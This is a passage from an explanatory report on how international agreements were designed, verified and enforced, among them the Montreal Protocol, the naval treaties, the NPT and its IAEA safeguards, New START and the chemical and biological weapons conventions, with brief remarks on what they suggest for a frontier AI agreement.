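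The threat was believable because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests. Without an import ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to members. According to Barrett, the threat worked so well that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. This is slightly overstated, since the import ban applied in law from 1990, when most countries were still outside the treaty. But no large economy stayed out long enough to show the economic cost of lasting exclusion. For frontier AI, the closest counterpart to the ban might be refusing to supply advanced chips to countries outside an agreement.

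### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

India and China were the countries most able to spoil the agreement. Both used few CFCs per person in the 1980s but expected to use many more refrigerators, and India planned to expand its production. Their home markets were so large that they could also have withstood a trade ban better than most countries. They argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had caused more than 90 per cent of the problem. Sunstein suggests that the agreement's health benefits may also have looked smaller to them, because the skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin.

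The 1987 text offered developing countries a ten-year delay but otherwise only vague promises of help. India and China did not join. At the London meeting in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund and gave it $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Developed countries pay into the Fund on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. An executive committee, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, approves the projects, and agencies such as the World Bank help carry them out. The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $1.2 million on new equipment but would save $200,000 in running costs, the incremental cost would be $1 million. The Fund also paid to close chemical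 plants. In 1999 its committee approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to end their CFC production in stages.

Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett, and they passed $4 billion in the late 2010s. The parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the largest so far, partly to pay for phasing down HFCs. These sums, spread over more than three decades, are small compared with the benefits the EPA had forecast for the United States alone.

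In the ten-country example, a payment that covers a country's full cost of 4 raises its payoff from joining to 2z − 8, so it gains once five others have joined, instead of seven. Barrett thinks the money also made the trade threat legitimate (*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, 2009). The Fund ensured that poorer countries lost nothing by joining, while the trade ban penalized them if they stayed out. Without the payments, the threat would have looked like coercion by the countries that had caused the damage.

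*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic paper on the Protocol, argues that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable and that developing countries could have demanded larger payments. Because the delay let some countries keep making CFCs legally after others had to stop, smugglers in the 1990s could buy the chemicals cheaply abroad and sell them in the United States and Europe. But no major developing country withdrew, and China and India both stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses before their 2010 deadline.

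### The comparison with Kyoto

Comparing the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases, offers a way to test these explanations. Sunstein argues that the United States followed its perceived interests both times. It had pushed hardest for the ozone treaty, but it rejected Kyoto because influential studies suggested that Americans would lose from it even if every party complied. European governments had resisted ozone controls but championed Kyoto. Sunstein takes this as evidence that neither side was simply greener than the other.

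Barrett puts more weight on how the treaties were designed. Kyoto had no trade ban and set no limits for developing countries, and its targets for rich countries covered only five years. A party that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by first demanding a generous new limit. Canada agreed to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25 per cent above the 1990 level and the government had given up on the target. Kyoto also needed enough countries to ratify it before it took effect, but this threshold did little good by itself because it reassured countries that wanted to act together without punishing those that didn't want to act.

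Comparing Montreal with Kyoto can't show whether interests or treaty design mattered more, because Montreal had the advantage in both. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions for ozone were "unusually favourable". *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists similar advantages, including workable substitutes, scientific agreement and a danger that the public could easily picture. Kyoto also could not have simply copied Montreal's trade ban in Article 4. Making almost anything releases carbon dioxide, so a climate trade ban would have to depend on how goods were made, and experts had rejected that kind of ban for CFCs.

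HFCs allow a fairer comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols because both have covered them. Under Kyoto, HFCs shared a single limit with carbon dioxide and other gases. Developed countries' combined emissions of HFCs and two other kinds of industrial gas rose by 10 per cent between 1990 and 2006. Barrett argued in 2009 that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal would do better, and in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. This suggests that a treaty's design matters even when the chemical is the same, although manufacturers also had better substitutes by 2016. In the slides *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett (2016) concludes more generally that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

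### Learning which uses could end

In 1987, neither governments nor companies knew what their costs would be, although accounts based on payoffs tend to assume that governments did. Nobody could say how soon an electronics factory could give up CFC-113 or whether an aircraft could fly safely without halons. Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and David Victor, a political scientist, think the treaty succeeded because it was a good way to find out. *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (Sabel and Victor 2016) proposed a new approach to coordinating climate policy, and their 2022 book *Fixing the Climate* presents the Montreal Protocol as a model for it.

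By one account, the parties to the protocol began with a broad goal and provisional limits. They then set up committees for each kind of use of the chemicals, staffed largely by engineers from the industries concerned, who tested alternatives and compared results. If a substitute worked, the parties could tighten the schedule for everyone. If it failed, they could grant an exemption and review it later. Companies had reason to cooperate because the default was a ban, and a firm that withheld what it knew risked a deadline set by people who understood its business less well.

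Electronics makers, for example, had used CFC-113 as a solvent to wash residue off circuit boards. Many switched to water-based cleaners, and others found a soldering method that left so little residue that the boards did not need washing. Negotiators in 1987 could not have included these changes in a cost estimate. Such discoveries help explain why the 50 per cent cut of 1987 became a full phase-out, and why the treaty cost the United States even less than the $21 billion the EPA had expected.

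Barrett describes much the same process. Once the technology panel identified an alternative, the parties could phase out the old chemical, which gave companies a reason to look for the next alternative. Barrett disagrees with Sabel and Victor about what makes cooperation possible. Barrett's theory is that negotiators need to get the incentives right, above all the penalty for staying out. Sabel and Victor think governments can start before they know their interests, because those interests will change as they learn. Learning accounts well for the tightening of the limits and for technical advances that a trade ban could not have supplied, such as new ways to clean circuit boards. But learning would not have brought in India, which wanted to be paid, and the trade ban also helped to bring countries in.

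### What happens when a party breaks the rules

According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, the 1987 text left later meetings to decide how to handle violations. The parties adopted a provisional procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. A party can report doubts about another's compliance, the Ozone Secretariat can raise a problem it finds in the data, and a government can report that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then looks for a friendly solution, usually a plan with dates for getting back within the limits. The full meeting of the parties makes the final decision. It can offer help, issue a warning, or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals with other members.

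The largest early case of non-compliance was Russia, which admitted in 1995 that it could not end CFC production on time. The parties restricted its exports and backed international funding to help it comply, and Russia closed its CFC plants around the end of 2000. India and China had joined under a similar combination of money and a trade threat. This approach suits a government that wants to comply but cannot afford to, and is willing to admit it.

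In 2009 Barrett described compliance with the Protocol as nearly perfect. But the Secretariat measures compliance from governments' own figures, which leave out any production that a government does not know about or chooses to hide.

### The unexplained rise in CFC-11

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that somebody was making CFC-11 again, although governments had been reporting almost no production for years. Leaks from old foam and equipment continued but should have been shrinking.

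Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions of CFC-11 without visiting a factory because they know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys it. In the mid-2010s the air held about 5.5 million tonnes of the gas, which has an average lifetime of about fifty years, so some 110,000 tonnes should have disappeared each year. If the total fell by only 40,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 70,000. Montzka's team found that the concentration had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before, and calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25 per cent. The gas was also becoming more concentrated in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

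The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then telephoned Chinese companies that made insulating foam. Eighteen firms in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. The phase-out of HCFCs may have made matters worse by raising the price of the chemical that many foam makers had adopted to replace CFC-11.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China, and the team used weather models to work out where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.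 The stations could not detect emissions from the rest of China or from most other possible sources of the remainder.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production sites and prosecuted some of the people involved. Worldwide emissions fell by about 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Because the drop came so soon after the exposure, the publicity and the enforcement that followed are the most likely causes, although the measurements cannot prove it.

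The formal non-compliance procedure played little part. The parties asked for more information and discussed the problem at their meetings, but they did not suspend China's rights or cut off its trade. No one announced the rise for about five years, and the evidence came from scientists whose instruments were not part of the treaty's reporting system. They could detect the violation because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades, so emissions from even a secret factory eventually affect measurements in Hawaii.

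## Have nuclear and naval arms treaties held rivals back?

Governments can't detect a stored warhead by sampling the air, as they can with CFC-11, so those that want arms limits must either find other ways to check on one another or limit only weapons too big to hide.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at a cost that strained their budgets. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets by tonnage. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these totals:

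| Tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. The three largest navies also had to scrap every capital ship not on an agreed list, including most of those still under construction. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

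Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without them, either fleet would have found it hard to fight near Japan. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened his country.

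The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) did not provide for inspectors. It only required each power to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and to give the ship's dimensions and displacement. Foreign naval attachés could see a battleship in a shipyard but could not verify its displacement. Japan later declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their true displacement.

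The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships largely worked. Between its signing in 1922 and the end of 1936, the three largest navies began only two new battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty. But while the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, it did not limit how many a navy could build. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, and navies now competed to build ships up to the limit. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those caps.

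Many Japanese officers regarded the lower ratio as a humiliation, and they gained influence as Japan expanded into China. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, so both naval treaties would lapse at the end of 1936, as Time reported. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials doubted that inspectors alone could stop others from building them. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. A group led by the State Department's Dean Acheson and the public-power administrator David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. Anyone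 else running one would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added "swift and sure" punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy all atomic weapons before agreeing on controls. It also refused to give up its veto.

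Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. If the plan then collapsed, only the Americans would have had bombs and the knowledge of how to build them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal with no way of knowing whether Soviet scientists were still working on a bomb, which they were. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

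A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had already made the bomb a priority, and he was unlikely to let an outside body run Soviet industry. The US Senate might not have accepted foreign ownership of American plants either.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, left ownership with states. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

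The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. They work much like a financial audit. For each area of a plant, the operator reports how much nuclear material it holds and how much comes in and goes out. Inspectors then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 50 and ends with 108, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Inspectors check the figures by weighing items and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material.

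The IAEA judges a shortfall of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion |
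|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | One year |

At large plants, measurement error limits the audit's precision. If a reprocessing plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Monthly balances reduce the uncertainty for each period to about 7 kilograms, but an operator could still take a little each month. Inspectors at such plants therefore also monitor the process continuously with cameras and instruments.

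### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq, a party to the NPT, got around the inspection system without touching the material that inspectors were counting. The IAEA regularly checked its declared stocks and found them in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with giant electromagnets of a type the Americans had used in the 1940s. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

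The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, under which a state also reports on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually with a day's notice, and take environmental samples, since enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so the states that raise the most suspicion can refuse it.

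Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but other states failed to enforce the treaty. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Its neighbours and the United States had known about the problem for more than a decade, but they judged that a war to stop it would do too much harm.

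### From counting launchers to counting warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest nuclear powers, began limiting their arsenals in 1972 with two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. The theory was that a country with strong defences would push its rival to build more missiles to overwhelm them. The second agreement, SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, with land-based launchers held at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union.

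Neither side would admit inspectors, so the SALT I negotiators limited what satellites could count. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and SALT I did not restrict this. Competition shifted to what the treaty did not count, as it had with cruisers in the 1920s. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, though the number of launchers hardly changed.

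Later treaties tried to close the gap with counting rules. SALT II, which both sides signed in 1979 and largely observed until 1986 without ratifying it, treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads by crediting each type of missile with a fixed number. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads that were really on board. Take a missile that can carry eight warheads but has only four:

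| Treaty | What it counted | How this missile counted |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Launchers | One launcher |
| START I | Warheads credited to the missile type | Eight warheads |
| New START | Warheads on board | Four warheads |

The New START rule was more accurate but required much more intrusive checks. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base, and the host country had to open its front section and let them count the objects inside. The host could cover the objects to protect secret designs. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

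Governments had first accepted this kind of access in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country for thirteen years to check what left it. A complete ban was easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single missile proved a violation. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. With China also free to build such missiles, the United States withdrew in August 2019.

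New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). But it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. A country with 1,500 warheads on missiles and 50 bombers carrying 16 weapons each would have had 2,300 weapons but been counted as having 1,550. The treaty also didn't cover short-range "tactical" weapons or warheads in storage.

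Total stockpiles have nevertheless fallen a long way. The US government has declassified these figures for its own:

| Year | US warheads, excluding retired ones |
|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,255 |
| 1989 | 22,217 |
| 1994 | 10,979 |
| 2009 | 5,113 |
| 2023 | 3,748 |

The Soviet stockpile peaked later, at around 40,000 warheads in 1986, when the world total was about 70,000. By January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 between them, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

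### The end of New START and the 2026 NPT conference

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Inspections had stopped when the pandemic began in 2020, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, although both governments said they were keeping to the numerical limits.

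No treaty has replaced New START. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump turned him down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), from the week the treaty expired, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if that deal existed, it was not legally binding and would have ended in August.

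The disagreement is mainly about which countries a treaty should bind. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the State Department's Thomas DiNanno, who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", given China's build-up and Russia's tactical weapons. Russia replies that a broader treaty should also include Britain and France. China has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, make deep cuts.

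On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The same three governments, with Britain and France, had issued that declaration in 2022, and the five have had a formal dialogue since 2010. Trump said afterwards that it was hard to ask a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for early three-way talks on disarmament, according to *Рябков* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT.

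The NPT remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. They review it about every five years, and on 22 May 2026 the review conference ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the paragraph. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because such disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. But the 2026 conference's president said that more than one section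 was in difficulty, and negotiators had already cut a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START. The 1970 bargain depends on those talks, so the non-nuclear states might have been no happier with a text that left out Iran.

### How states may leave

Arms treaties usually let countries leave, because few governments would accept permanent limits on their defences. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compared the exit terms of earlier treaties as a guide for an agreement on AI. He found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.

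| Treaty | Duration | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until a party gave notice | Two years, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and 2003 |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
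| START I | 15 years | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, extended by 5 | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

All the nuclear treaties in the table set nearly the same test for withdrawal. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain what those events are, but no court or committee decides whether it is right. The United States cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states when it left the ABM Treaty, and Russia could object but not block the withdrawal. Many governments still dispute that North Korea validly left the NPT, but their objections have not affected its arsenal.

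Notice of withdrawal is useful only if it gives the other parties time to respond before a breakout, when a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability first. A battleship took about four years to build, so Japan's rivals had time to start their own. But a state with separated plutonium may need only weeks to make it into a bomb, and it could do the preparatory work while still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty requires only three months' notice. Even four months was shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months and keeps a state bound if it is fighting a war when the notice runs out, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

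### Would states have held back anyway?

Sceptics argue that treaties only record what states already intend to do. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between states that do not need it. In his view, rivals that truly fear each other will not agree to anything important, and states on good terms have little reason to arm against each other.

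The stockpile figures partly support his view. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, but START I took effect only in December 1994. The Cold War had ended, and in 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced large cuts in tactical weapons without a treaty or any inspections. Similarly, when the Washington Naval Treaty was signed, the US Congress was already reluctant to pay for the battleships it had ordered. And most members of the NPT have never tried to build a bomb, so their compliance is little evidence of the treaty's effect.

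But what states would have done anyway often depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Katō accepted a smaller Japanese fleet because the Americans would shrink theirs too, and he had no intention of cutting it alone. The treaty therefore did more than record his plans, as an agreement can in a coordination game.

States' behaviour after leaving these treaties is also evidence against the sceptics. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a previously banned range sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, and it began installing missile interceptors in Alaska two years after leaving the ABM Treaty. Japan built the battleship Yamato after leaving the naval treaties. If these treaties had only described what governments wanted, their end would have made little difference. Gray could reply that each treaty failed when it was needed, because a party's interests had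 changed. That fairly describes how they ended, but by then the INF Treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of American forces for nearly three decades, and out of Russian forces for most of that time.

The NPT is harder to assess because it has no clear before and after. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees explain part of the difference, since they gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own bombs. States with no interest in the bomb were also more likely to join the treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for this in a 2016 study, and still found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty was part of the pressure on South Korea, which had a secret weapons programme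 in the early 1970s. It ratified the NPT in 1975, after Canada and the United States made ratification a condition of help with its civilian reactors.

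## Why was the chemical weapons ban verified while the biological weapons ban was evaded?

A single banned missile was enough to prove a violation of the INF Treaty. Inspectors rarely find such clear evidence of chemical or biological violations, because both fields are dual use, meaning they have peaceful and harmful purposes. A factory that makes pesticides or vaccines has much of the equipment a weapons programme would need. Governments have nevertheless banned chemical and biological weapons completely.

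The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states go on making them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which followed in 1993, also ban developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons each covers. The CWC has 193 members, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), and the BWC has 189 (Prior, 2026).

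| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | 4 |
| Routine inspections | Yes | No |
| If one member suspects another | It can demand an inspection | It can complain to the UN Security Council |

### How the chemical ban works

Under the CWC's general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The criterion covers newly invented poisons, which a fixed list would miss. It also covers chlorine, which armies used in the First World War but which a list would have had to leave out because it purifies drinking water. A waterworks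 can lawfully store 20 tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into bombs.

Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also lists the chemicals that most need watching. Negotiators chose them for their toxicity, their history in chemical warfare and their commercial usefulness, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. The lists, called schedules, determine how closely inspectors look, but they do not limit what the treaty bans.

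| Schedule | Chemicals | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Those with some commercial uses | Plants declare them above thresholds of between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne a year |
| 3 | Those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Plants declare output above 30 tonnes a year, and sites above 200 tonnes are open to inspection |

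Companies must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. A new member must make its first declarations within 30 days. Inspectors then check whether what they see matches the state's declarations, as with IAEA safeguards. They also look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

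Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, while roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, an average site would be inspected about once every 21 years, although inspectors visit sites handling the most dangerous chemicals much more often. The treaty also limits yearly inspections in each country, which protects those with large industries from constant visits. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined, the limit is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could therefore receive up to eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 could receive up to 20.

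Routine inspections cover only declared plants, so the treaty also provides challenge inspections, in which one member can demand that inspectors go to any place in another. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. The executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with 31 of its 41 votes. The host may, however, keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and may then cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

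No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that suspects a rival may not want to reveal its sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but states have less reason to fear it after so many years without a request.

The treaty also penalises countries that stay out, much as the Montreal Protocol does. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members or, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members require a certificate of peaceful use. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

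### The declared stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

Eight countries declared chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States had by far the largest stocks. The treaty originally gave all eight until 2007 to destroy everything, and the last extension for Russia and the United States ended in 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, after more than 30 years of work, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. By then OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of weapons. The delay came mostly from the cost and danger of the work. Inspectors could confirm only the destruction of declared weapons, and SpaceWar, a defence news site, noted at the time that some states were believed to have secret reserves.

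Syria was the clearest case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Syrian forces continued to attack people with chlorine, which is not on any of the convention's schedules, and sarin, which the government claimed to have given up.

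OPCW teams could interview survivors, analyse samples and point out gaps in Syria's declaration, but they couldn't search the country freely during a civil war. At first they also had no authority to name the attacker. A joint team with the United Nations identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year the treaty's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one on the town of Douma that killed 43 people. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, but President Bashar al-Assad still didn't disclose the rest of his programme. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and they soon suspected that the programme had used far more sites than he had declared.

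The OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared chemical weapons stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, in March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The Skripals survived, but a local woman later died after handling the discarded container. Both poisonings involved tiny amounts. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but had no mandate to say who was responsible. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

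In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. In 2020 OPCW laboratories found a related agent, not covered by the new entries, in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The poisoning still broke the treaty, because the general-purpose criterion covers toxic chemicals whether or not they are listed. But Russia faced little punishment from the OPCW itself. Britain never demanded a challenge inspection, and the most visible penalty was Russia's failure to win re-election to the executive council in 2023.

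### The Soviet programme and how it came to light

The BWC's central ban also depends on purpose. It covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. But *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that the treaty relied on its members to police one another. A state with evidence of a violation could consult the suspect or ask the Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Members later agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not send it.

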